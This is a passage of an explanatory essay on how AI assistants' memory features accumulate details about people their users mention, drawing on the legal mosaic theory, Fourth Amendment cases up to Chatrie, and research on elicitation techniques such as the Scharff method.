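# AI assistant memory and the build-up of sensitive information about other people

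## How chat assistants come to hold information about other people

Chat assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. The language model inside an assistant does not retain anything between conversations on its own. If it seems to recall something, the provider has stored that detail and supplied it again. Providers store such details mainly as chat logs, which contain the full text of a user's conversations, and as memory, which is a much shorter set of notes or summaries that the assistant keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones.

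Users often mention other people when they ask an assistant how to answer a difficult manager, what to cook for a friend, or whether a brother's symptoms sound serious. The manager, the friend and the brother are persons mentioned, meaning people whose details enter the assistant through someone else's use of it. They usually don't know that this has happened, and the memory settings belong to the user's account, not to them. A company or a charity can be in the same position. Any single detail may be harmless, but there is a risk of aggregation, which means bringing separate details together so that they reveal more than each does alone.

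In an invented example, a user spends four months asking an assistant for help with running an office. While fixing a rota, the user mentions that a colleague, R., has stopped taking late shifts. Some weeks later, in a chat about meeting dates, the user says that R. is away every second Thursday. In a chat about a seating plan, the user mentions that R. has asked for a desk near the lifts, and in one about travel bookings, that R. has declined a work trip. The user had a sensible reason for each remark, and none states that R. is receiving medical treatment, but anyone who read all four together might suspect it. How much weight that suspicion deserves depends on how often people in good health do the same four things.

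### From a remark to a memory

The provider first logs the conversation, usually as a chat history that the user can scroll through. A model then picks out or summarises what looks useful, either during the chat or in the background afterwards. The provider stores these notes under the user's account, separately from the log. When the user opens a new chat, the software either loads all the notes or searches for those relevant to the question. The model reads them along with the new message, much as if the user had typed them again.

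The way assistants select and summarise information has changed most. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company post of June 2026, describes this change in ChatGPT. The first memory feature, launched in April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It would probably not have recorded a passing remark about R. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that composes memory from many past chats. A more capable version began to reach users in June 2026. Memory can now include what comes up naturally in conversation, without a request to remember it, which OpenAI considers an advantage. The four remarks about R. came up in this way. One of the company's sample preferences is an instruction not to bring up someone called Stan again, which ChatGPT can follow in later chats only if it keeps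 something about Stan in memory.

Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, shows what the early background version produced. Willison, a software developer, got ChatGPT to print the summary it held of his chats. It placed him in Half Moon Bay, California, citing separate conversations about local elections, restaurants, pelicans and travel plans. At the time, ChatGPT loaded this summary into every new chat, and when Willison asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, the picture included a Half Moon Bay sign. OpenAI has since replaced that system, and the passages Willison published describe him, not his acquaintances. They still show how summarising combined mentions from unrelated chats over several months into one plain statement of where he lives.

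The remarks about R. could be stored in several places at once, and it matters which. Saved notes are separate items that a user can read and delete one at a time. A summary of past chats combines such items, so it may bring the remarks together before anyone asks about R. The full log leaves the remarks scattered, in the user's own words and with their original context. Data from connected accounts, such as a mailbox or calendar, may not have appeared in any chat until the assistant fetched it.

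Remarks scattered across a log are still easy to collect, though. Claude's paid plans include a search that finds relevant passages in past chats and adds them to the current one. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* suggests, among other requests, asking what the user and Claude have discussed on a given topic, and a colleague's name would serve as the topic. Search and memory generation have separate switches, so a user who turns memory off may still be able to retrieve all four remarks from the log.

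### What the current products keep

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. There is no separate storage limit on what it can refer to from past chats. Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT may use, but OpenAI warns that this high-level summary can leave out details. Saved notes are stored separately from the chat log, so a note about R. can remain after the chat it came from is deleted.

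Other assistants also hold more than their users can see. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five commercial assistants in June and July 2026 and found a gap between visible memory, which the user can open, and internal memory, which the user cannot. Of the seven assistants they name as having long-term memory, only Mistral's leaves it off by default, so for most people, details about colleagues and relatives start to accumulate without anyone choosing it.

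Claude now saves memory as a set of topics during the chat. Anthropic's list of what Claude remembers includes "the people and places in your work and life". An older system, still used on some enterprise plans, rewrote a summary every 24 hours. Its list covered the user's role, projects and preferences but didn't mention people or places. In Anthropic's example of the new memory, a user asks Claude to draft an update for their manager, and Claude's memory already includes who the manager is and how the manager likes updates written.

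By default, Claude does not store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* also lists information that Claude will not save at all, including criminal history and immigration status. A filter based on subject would probably stop little in R.'s case, because shifts, Thursdays, desks and trips are not health topics.

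Google's version is Personal Intelligence, a Gemini feature launched in the United States in January 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Google has since begun offering it in most of the world, though not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. Users have to opt in, and they choose which apps to connect from Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps, Shopping and YouTube history. Google promises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world", and says that Gemini can work out how information in different apps is related. This aggregation is the feature's selling point, and by design it covers the people around the user. To personalise answers from Photos, users must first turn on Face Groups, which sorts pictures by the faces in them, including other people's, and mark which face is their own.

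According to Meta, Meta AI saves details when a user asks it to and may also save them automatically, except on certain topics, where the user has to ask. Accounts that a user has linked share the same memory, and Meta AI adds profile information and activity on Meta's other services. In *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025), Meta said the assistant would remember things only from one-to-one chats, not group chats. This excludes what friends say in a group, but not what one friend later tells the assistant about another.

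Personal agents, which pursue a user's goals over hours or days and open apps and websites as needed, go further than any of these. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents one that can read a user's mail with permission and act on details "only mentioned once". The technology news site tbreak reports that Muse can also connect to calendars, health and fitness services and smart-home tools. In Meta's showcase example, a dinner party, Muse suggests a menu and remembers the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. This is helpful, but a dietary restriction can follow from a religion or an illness, and the friends told their host, not Meta. The protections Meta describes, such as keeping conversations away from its advertising systems and letting the user tell Muse to forget something, leave every decision with the user.

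OpenAI's rival product is Dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". The Japanese edition of that announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots also work inside the office messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to Capelouto's *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (2026). They read only what the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), but a connected work account contains a lot of information about colleagues. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Plus subscribers worldwide could use dots and that dots would be on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. In one of its examples, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange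 the shifts. Rearranging shifts requires knowing who can work when, and sometimes why someone can't, which is how R. first came up.

### How people who do not use an assistant enter it

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that providers built for one user but that came to involve other people. They identified 118 separate instances of risk and five ways that other people become involved. In three of these, the other person takes some part: several people share an assistant, an assistant writes to or negotiates with someone on its user's behalf, or separate accounts share back-end storage. In the other two, the person does not operate the assistant at all, but the user's material includes information about them or a sensor picks them up.

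There is little research on people in R.'s position. Chen and colleagues counted 123 appearances of other people across the 118 instances. The person was involved indirectly in only 23 of these appearances, and entered through information about them in just 8. The review included only work that demonstrated or argued for a risk, so these figures reflect what researchers have chosen to study, not how often assistants take in details about outsiders.

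The simplest way for a chat assistant to get information about other people is for users to mention them in conversation. This requires no file, connected account or permission, and it is how the assistant receives all four remarks about R. It also happens when a user describes someone else while briefing an agent before a negotiation, a case that Chen and colleagues include.

Pasting brings in more information about other people, because users paste whole documents to get help with one part. A user who wants a reply drafted may copy an entire email thread, including signatures, phone numbers and an aside about why someone missed a meeting. Wording in the pasted text can also affect what is stored. Jarin and colleagues gave assistants text containing phrases such as "remember" or "save this", as one colleague might write to another, and then asked for an ordinary task. Compared with chats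 that gave personal details without those phrases, storage rose by 25 percent in Microsoft's Copilot, 15 percent in Claude and 10 percent in Gemini, mostly through sensitive details. The details belonged to invented users, so the test does not measure what assistants store about other people mentioned in the text. Still, the same effect would seem to occur with anyone's email, where a sentence meant for a colleague could prompt the colleague's assistant to save a note.

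A user who connects a mailbox does not select the text the assistant reads. Other people wrote much of that text, and they wrote it for the mailbox's owner. OpenAI says ChatGPT's connection to Outlook can search messages, look up people and reach shared mailboxes the user has access to. For Gmail, OpenAI offers eligible users tasks that run when a new message arrives, so the assistant may process a message before its recipient has read it. Privacy International noted in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* that ChatGPT may save some data from connected services to memory. Chen and colleagues point out that messages, calendars and documents together can connect scattered information about the people a user knows. For example, a calendar shared across R.'s team could reveal the alternate Thursdays without anyone mentioning them.

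Assistants with microphones and cameras can collect information about other people without the user writing anything. Chen and colleagues' review includes studies of note-taking assistants that capture everyone in a meeting, wearable devices that process the speech of family members and passers-by, and headsets whose cameras show the assistant whoever is in the room. In some cases, the assistant mistook a bystander's interruption for a request from the user. Meta says that trained staff help review stored voice recordings and transcripts from the assistant on its Quest headsets, and that it alters the pitch of voices as a protection. Muse is due to come to Meta's AI glasses, which people wear around others.

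Assistants receive information about organisations by the same routes, such as when an employee asks for help with a launch timetable, pastes a supplier's quotation, connects a work mailbox or lets an assistant take notes in a planning meeting. Much of the research is about use at work, and Chen and colleagues found more instances of risk in enterprise and organisational settings, 31 of the 118, than in any other. Anthropic lists project details and ongoing work among the things Claude remembers, and its example of a useful memory is a deadline that has moved. A moved deadline reveals little by itself, but combined with a new supplier, a hiring plan and a cancelled order, it may reveal a product that the company has not announced.

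Employers have some control over what assistants remember. Claude's memory is off by default on Team and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI leaves its newest form of memory off by default in workspaces for healthcare and other regulated work. These settings do not apply to an employee's personal account, and suppliers or customers whose plans the employee discusses have no control over them.

### Four views of the problem

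R.'s colleague did nothing unusual and every remark was true, so it is unclear what went wrong, if anything did. One view is that the harm comes from accumulation, because four remarks stored together expose R. in a way that the same remarks made in passing to four different people would not. A second view is that the fault lies in the conversation, and that assistants should not draw people out, whether by asking why R. is away on Thursdays or by talking as though the reason were already known. A third is that where the information goes matters most, since remarks that belong in a rota may harm R. if they reach an employer or insurer. A fourth is that memory is useful enough to keep, provided that the assistant and its provider guard access to what it holds.

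## The case that accumulation is itself the harm: the mosaic theory in law

The view that accumulation is itself the harm has a long history in American law, mostly in cases about spies and the police. Lawyers call it the mosaic theory: a collection of facts can deserve protection even if no single fact in it does. Each fact is like a tile, which shows very little until someone sets it beside the others. Applied to people, the argument runs roughly as follows:

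1. Several facts together can reveal something that none of them reveals alone.
2. While the facts stay scattered, a person is fairly safe from that discovery, because few people would go to the trouble of collecting them.
3. Whoever collects the facts removes this safety, even if they came by each fact properly.
4. Collecting facts can therefore harm a person even if no single disclosure did, and the law should judge the collection as a whole.

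Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, points out that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world but becomes controversial when someone uses it to argue for withholding a document or restraining the police. The American government has used it to withhold information from the public, and citizens have used it to keep their own information from the government.

### Keeping government secrets

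In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of international messages. To prove their case, they needed to know whether the agency had intercepted any of theirs. The government refused to give even a yes or no for each plaintiff, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The judges reasoned that a foreign intelligence service could compare such answers with what it already knew and work out which channels the Americans were watching. They wrote that intelligence work had become "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger business.

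The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Between 1953 and 1966, the CIA funded research on controlling human behaviour through a programme called MKULTRA, which involved at least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers. Two members of the public requested their names under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names because they were intelligence sources. It also let the agency withhold the names of institutions that had not agreed to disclosure, because someone who knew which university had taken part might deduce which of its scientists had done the work. The justices thought judges should defer to the agency's director, who could see how a trivial-looking item fitted with others.

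Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, has a rule of this kind for classifying documents. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. For example, a military base's canteen orders, fuel deliveries and cancelled leave might each be unclassified, but a document listing all three could show that a unit was about to move. Classification also affects what the public can obtain. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) explains that the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for national security records depends on the president's classification order.

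David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, objected in 2005 to how agencies and courts were using the theory. In an abstract that appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, Pozen accepts that the theory is "essentially valid" but finds its applications unfalsifiable. Almost any record can be called a piece of the mosaic, and a claim about a canteen order is as hard to disprove as a claim about a list of troops. To rebut either claim, a requester would need to know which other pieces an adversary holds and what they would show together. The government does not have to say, and sometimes could not do so without giving away the secret.

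Even finding out how the government uses the theory has been hard. Shapiro asked the FBI for records of how it thinks about mosaic theory when handling information requests. He had to go to the appeals court in Washington, which ruled that the FBI had not sufficiently explained its response (Justia, *Shapiro v. Department of Justice*, 2019).

Defenders of secrecy can reply that a judge does not know what a foreign intelligence service already holds, and that nobody can take back a record after its release. These are good reasons for caution, but they would justify withholding nearly everything. Pozen proposed keeping the theory but having judges scrutinize claims more closely. In a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he described one court that had tested a mosaic claim itself and rejected it. The wording of the compilation rule also leaves room for such a test, because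 the items must reveal an additional association, and the mere possibility that somebody might find one is not enough.

### Limiting what the government gathers and releases

In *Justice Department v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the same idea to protect a private person. A CBS journalist and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal record, or rap sheet, of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept rap sheets on more than 24 million people, and much of the information in them was already public in some courthouse or police station. The Court still held that the FBI could refuse the request. It distinguished scattered records that a diligent researcher might find from "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". Medico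 had a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records, and releasing even a single rap sheet would have harmed it.

The later cases concern the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Police usually need a warrant to carry out a "search". Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a bugged phone booth, courts have often decided what counts as a search by asking whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Traditionally, they asked this about each step of an investigation separately, so if no single step was a search, the investigation as a whole wasn't one either. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, describes an officer who moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down. Courts treat these as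 two separate acts.

The appeals court in Washington departed from this method in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Police and FBI agents had fixed a GPS tracker to a car driven by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing drugs, and followed its movements for 28 days. Any passer-by could have watched any one of the trips, but the judges reasoned that none would have watched them all, and that the whole month revealed more than the trips did separately. Someone who knew all of a person's travels, they wrote, could deduce regular churchgoing, heavy drinking or outpatient medical treatment. A colleague's remarks about R., who is away every second Thursday, might likewise suggest outpatient treatment. *New Law Review Article*, a notice on a Fourth Amendment blog, points out that the court had borrowed the mosaic theory from the government's own secrecy cases.

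The case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search, but the majority opinion relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device to the car. Five justices, in two concurring opinions, considered the tracking itself. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, thought that long-term tracking was a search in most investigations but short-term tracking was not. He did not say exactly when tracking became a search, only that in this case it surely had before four weeks. Justice Sotomayor would have asked whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn "their political and religious beliefs, sexual habits, and so on" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What's the Status of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?*, 2012).

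In *Jones* the police had collected the information themselves. When a company has collected the information, the government can also invoke the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose constitutional privacy in records they voluntarily give to a company. The third party here is the company, not someone in R.'s position. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), on a bank's copies of a customer's cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), on the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled. In *Miller* the Court reasoned that customers take the risk that a company will pass on what they reveal to it.

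*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) tested this doctrine on mobile phones. Police investigating robberies at Radio Shack shops had obtained, without a warrant, records of the masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records logged his location an average of 101 times a day, but only to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. One phone company handed over 127 days of records, and the police ordered seven days' worth from another.

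By five votes to four, the Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether obtaining them for a shorter period would be one too. People carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and the police could use the records to retrace anyone's past movements, including those of people nobody had suspected at the time. The majority declined to apply the third-party doctrine because they considered the records far more revealing than dialled numbers, and did not think that people "share" their location in any ordinary sense by carrying a phone.

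### How much is too much

Kerr, who gave the theory its name in this area of law, thinks courts should reject it. If 28 days of tracking is a search and one trip is not, judges have to decide when tracking becomes a search. They also have to decide which data to count together, such as GPS tracking with phone records or one officer's surveillance with another's, how to write a warrant for a mosaic search, and who may challenge such a search. Kerr expects that courts would need many years to answer these questions, by which time the technologies would be obsolete, and that the attempt would discourage legislatures from passing privacy laws. If new technology calls for more protection, he would prefer judges to rule that certain investigative steps are always searches.

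Judge David Sentelle raised a more basic objection when *Maynard* was before the appeals court. He wrote that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in one trip on the highway, and added, "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes this line while defending the theory.

Several weak clues can add up to a serious suspicion, which Sentelle's arithmetic does not account for. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 percent of office workers are having regular medical treatment, and that each of the four remarks about R. is twice as likely to be true of someone in treatment as of someone who is not. One remark raises the chance that R. is in treatment from 5 percent to about 10 percent. If the remarks are independent, all four raise it to about 46 percent. Sentelle could answer that his zeros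 measure legal expectations of privacy, not information. But that answer assumes that people's expectations apply to each trip rather than to the whole month, which is the point in dispute.

Kerr's objection is harder to answer, because he agrees that the worry behind the theory is legitimate. An early reply from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, called his objections forceful but concluded that some shift towards a mosaic view would be necessary. Following someone around the clock once took so much work and money that the police rarely did it, and technology has made it easy. Alito pointed out in *Jones* that police who are unsure whether they have tracked someone for too long can always seek a warrant. A vague line is therefore easier for the police to work with than for a company, which has no judge to ask when deciding whether to add a fifth remark about R. to its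 memory.

### *Chatrie* and two hours of data

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) dealt with much less data. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police could not identify him, but camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a mobile phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were in a given area at a given time. The warrant was directed at Google and covered a 150-metre radius around the credit union. Google's Location History feature had more than 500 million users and recorded their phones' locations about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres.

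The police narrowed the search in three stages. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle. For three of the nine, the data showed journeys to or from homes, a school and a hospital. The police then chose three users, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who was later convicted of the robbery. The other two apparently had nothing to do with it, according to *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026).

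On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the police had carried out a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it by treating the location data as Chatrie's property. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. The majority left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The government mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal little about a person's life, and that a single stop at a doctor's office does not show the reason for the visit. This argument uses the mosaic theory in reverse, implying that if it takes a lot of information to reveal a person's life, the police should be free to collect a little.

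Kagan replied that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that the police can choose the hours and place, such as those of a political rally. She rejected any minimum length. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still carried out a search, and in *Katz* the police had recorded just 18 minutes of conversation. She also raised Kerr's point that lines are hard to draw, but as a reason to have no minimum. If six hours of data were exempt, she asked, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30?

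Her other reason was that the police could select the two hours, with hindsight, from a database that covered all of a user's movements. She called this "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit on its intrusive powers". The government had conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that whether something is a search cannot depend on what it finds.

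The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. Location History was optional, and only an estimated third of account holders had turned it on. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to enable it and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, but did not say how often it would record their location. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or adding a calendar entry, requires a similar choice. In her view, people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

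Alito thought the police had obtained too little to justify extending *Carpenter*. The data covered two hours, centred on a public place, and came from a feature that Chatrie had chosen to use. Alito also asked whether the police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He thought the third-party doctrine squarely covered all of these records, even though they could reveal a person's life in as much detail as location data. He added that one company may offer phone plans, location services, payments and shopping, and has reasons to combine what it learns from each.

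The majority did not say what should happen to search histories. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information and may affect warrants that ask Google who entered particular search terms. A chat log is like a search history in that both contain questions a person sent to a company. Kagan compared Location History to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own, and a chat log resembles those too.

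The ruling will probably not help Chatrie, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a faulty warrant. Lopez expects judges to gradually erode the new protection as they rule on defendants whose data did contain evidence of a crime, and argues that legislation is necessary. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

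### Does the mosaic theory survive?

According to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, the decision may be the "practical end" of the mosaic theory. If obtaining two hours of data is already a search, courts don't need to decide whether two days would be too much. For phone location, the justices roughly followed Kerr's 2012 recommendation to declare one step a search regardless of the amount of data.

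NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from the defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, offers another reading, that the Court's concern has moved from how much data the police take to how much the database covers. A time limit does little to restrain officers who can choose any hours from a record of everything.

An older case, *United States v. Knotts* (1983), helps in judging between these readings. The Court held that police did not conduct a search when they used a beeper, a simple radio transmitter, to follow a car for hours from Minnesota to Wisconsin. *Chatrie* left that decision in place. Gorsuch asked why two hours of digital tracking should intrude on privacy if an officer could tail the same man for two hours without doing so. Both methods yield about two hours of movements, so the amount can't be the difference. But an officer follows one person from that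 moment on, while Google's records covered the past movements of hundreds of millions of people.

Reach is only part of the explanation. Kagan also distinguished *Knotts* because the beeper was rudimentary and the car had stayed on public roads, and her example of the rug involves no database. The decision ends the counting of hours for phone location, but aggregation is still part of its reasoning. Kagan called the government's access to phone records a "virtual panopticon", a description that would hardly fit a record of one bus journey.

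The theory may still be needed for data other than phone location. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the Chatrie decision as narrow and incremental. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, expect it to have much wider effects, but they also consider it unsettled whether the decision applies to number-plate readers and drones. One photograph of a car on a public road reveals very little, so a driver who objects to a year of such photographs would probably still have to argue that the collection reveals more than each photograph does.

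If the reach of a database matters most, it also matters when the search takes place. Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* notes that the majority left this question open. Gorsuch would say the search happened as soon as the government made Google look through its users' records, before any officer saw the results.

### What carries over to an assistant's memory

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so an AI company does not carry out a constitutional search when it stores what users say about R., and neither does a colleague who asks an assistant what it remembers. Police access is a separate matter, and rules about access determine whether police need a warrant for a chat log and whether R. could object. Laperruque and Ringrose already list "reverse AI prompt searches", which would identify people by what they typed to an assistant, among the techniques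 courts will have to consider. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* raised the possibility that investigators could compel companies to analyse several data streams together, and mentioned ChatGPT and Claude among the services that receive people's most sensitive questions.

The reasoning in *Reporters Committee* applies best to assistant memory. Charles Medico, like R., had not asked anyone to compile facts about him, and the Court recognised his interest in keeping them scattered even though many were public. An assistant's memory can also combine remarks from unrelated chats into a short summary. But a rap sheet is an official record with serious consequences for the person named in it, while the notes about R. are one colleague's remarks, some of which may be wrong or out of date.

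These cases do not establish that a company does wrong merely by accumulating information. They give stronger support to the claim that a large collection makes access to it more dangerous. The Court let the FBI withhold Medico's rap sheet but did not tell it to stop compiling rap sheets. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the justices objected to the police obtaining the records, not to the phone companies or Google storing them. The judges in *Maynard* did object to the gathering itself, but it was done by the police, who had the power to arrest and prosecute.

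The point about the reach of a database applies to assistants no matter who is searching. A limit on the number of notes about R. would do little if the user could still search the full chat log for R.'s name. The log might begin before anyone had a reason to be curious about R., just as Google's records began before the police had a suspect. It would be much patchier than those records, since Location History could record a position 720 times a day and the log contains four remarks over four months. The gaps make the log less revealing, but they also make a wrong conclusion about R. more likely, because the log may not explain the Thursdays.

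Google's decision to move location data onto users' devices suggests another response. The company kept the feature but gave up the central collection that police had been searching. If an assistant stored its memory only on the user's device, a search across all accounts would not reach the notes about R., but R.'s colleague, the person most likely to know who R. is, could still read them.

Kerr's problem of deciding what to count would be at least as hard for a provider as for a court. The provider would have to decide whether remarks in separate projects count together, whether to include a connected calendar, and whether two colleagues' accounts form one collection about R. or two. It could adapt Kerr's preferred solution by restricting one particular step, such as looking up everything an assistant holds about a named person, regardless of how much information is involved. But users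 have many innocent reasons to look up that information, including finding out what to delete.

Pozen's objection applies too. Any remark about R. could be part of a mosaic, and an assistant that refused to keep anything that might one day combine with something else could not help with a rota or keep track of a company's moved deadline. The compilation rule in Executive Order 13526 offers a narrower test: whether the stored items together reveal a specific sensitive fact that none of them reveals separately. A provider could apply that test to its own store more easily than a judge can guess what a foreign intelligence service knows. But its software would have to check whether the notes about R. point to medical treatment, and so draw the inference that the test is meant to prevent.

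## The case against assistants that draw people out: research on elicitation

In most of the mosaic cases, the records already existed, and the judges had to decide who could obtain them. An assistant's memory instead comes from conversation, and the assistant can influence what its user says. On the second view, this influence is the problem, because an assistant that draws people out may obtain details about R. that the user would otherwise have kept back.

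Elicitation, a technique spies use, means drawing information out of someone through ordinary conversation without revealing what the asker wants. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* applies the term to information that is not readily available. In a brochure on the subject, the FBI (2015) adds that elicitation can take place in person, by phone or in writing, and that the target may never notice it. *Elicitation* (2025), a bulletin from the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency (DCSA), defines the term in much the same way and cites guidance from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

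A hidden purpose does not in itself make a conversation wrong. The FBI's example of everyday elicitation is planning a surprise party, where someone has to find out a friend's schedule and favourite food without saying why.

### Why it works on people who would refuse a direct question

A direct question shows what the asker wants. If a stranger asked R.'s colleague whether R. was ill, the colleague would probably notice that this was private and refuse to answer. Elicitation works by keeping people from noticing that they are being asked for private information. The FBI lists the habits that elicitation exploits, which include politeness, gossip, a wish to seem well informed and a tendency to correct other people's mistakes. People also underestimate the value of information, especially if they don't know how someone else could use it.

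Many of the techniques in the FBI's brochure are ordinary conversational moves. A collector may say something false so that the listener corrects it, or guess that a price will be between five and fifteen dollars so that the listener supplies the figure. A leading question asks for a yes or no but also contains a presupposition, a fact that the listener confirms by not objecting to it. Either answer to "Did you work with integrated systems testing before you left that company?" confirms that the person left.

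One technique, which the FBI calls "Target the Outsider", closely fits R.'s situation. The collector asks about an organisation that the listener doesn't belong to, because friends, relatives and suppliers often know things about it but haven't learned what to keep to themselves. R.'s colleague is likewise an outsider to R.'s private life, and knows about the Thursdays but would not suffer if the reason got out. The FBI advises people to deflect suspicious questions by giving a vague answer, changing the subject or asking "Why do you ask?", which R. might well do if R. were in the conversation.

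Collectors can piece together a revealing picture from small details gathered over time. *Elicitation* (Naval Criminal Investigative Service, 2012) applies this argument to details about people, their colleagues and their work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency lists repeated, innocuous questions about someone's work or life among the techniques to watch for.

A handler, an officer who meets the same informants over months or years, can combine the small items in a file into a mosaic and can also bring them up in later conversations. If the handler mentions R.'s late shifts and Thursdays in passing, R.'s colleague may see little point in being discreet about the rest. An officer cannot use a file this way in a single conversation, however skilful it is.

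### The Scharff technique

The best-studied form of elicitation comes from Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator who interviewed hundreds of captured American and British pilots at an air force intelligence centre in Oberursel during the Second World War. *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects* (May, 2017) recounts that Scharff began by watching his colleagues and noting how the prisoners resisted. Prisoners said as little as they could and tried to work out what the interrogator wanted so that they could withhold it. They also thought it pointless to hide what he already knew, and Scharff could exploit this. One American colonel, Hub Zemke, was certain that Scharff had got something out of him, but said "I haven't the slightest idea what".

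Psychologists have condensed his method into five tactics:

1. The interviewer is friendly and keeps the meeting conversational.
2. The interviewer does not press for information and asks few questions, if any.
3. The interviewer seems to know it all already, and recounts known facts at the start. A source who wants to appear helpful then has to add something to them.
4. The interviewer offers claims for the source to confirm or deny, for example that an attack will take place at a railway station. Agreeing with a claim may feel less like informing on someone than answering a question does.
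5. The interviewer ignores new information, or treats it as old or unimportant, so that the source cannot tell which remark mattered.

Suppose an insurer's investigator wants to know whether R. is ill and chats with R.'s colleague about how hard rotas are. The investigator mentions the late shifts and the alternate Thursdays as if everyone knew about them, and remarks that the hospital days must be awkward to plan around. The colleague agrees and says at least they finish in June. The investigator then changes the subject to holidays. The colleague has confirmed a guess that R. has hospital days and revealed when they end, but may go home believing that the investigator learned nothing.

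### How much the technique obtains

Granhag, Montecinos and Oleszkiewicz (2015), in *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, carried out the first scientific test and devised the role-play that most later experiments use. Participants read about a terrorist group's plan for an attack and then play a source who talks to the police. The source needs help from the police but has reasons to protect the group, so participants are told to reveal neither too little nor too much. Researchers then count how many of the facts the source revealed were new to the interviewer.

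The first test of the Scharff technique, which then consisted of four tactics, had 93 participants. A third were interviewed with the technique, a third were asked only open questions, and a third were asked only specific questions. The three methods produced about the same amount of new information. May reports that the researchers attributed this to mixing the recital of known facts with the claims, instead of finishing one before starting the other.

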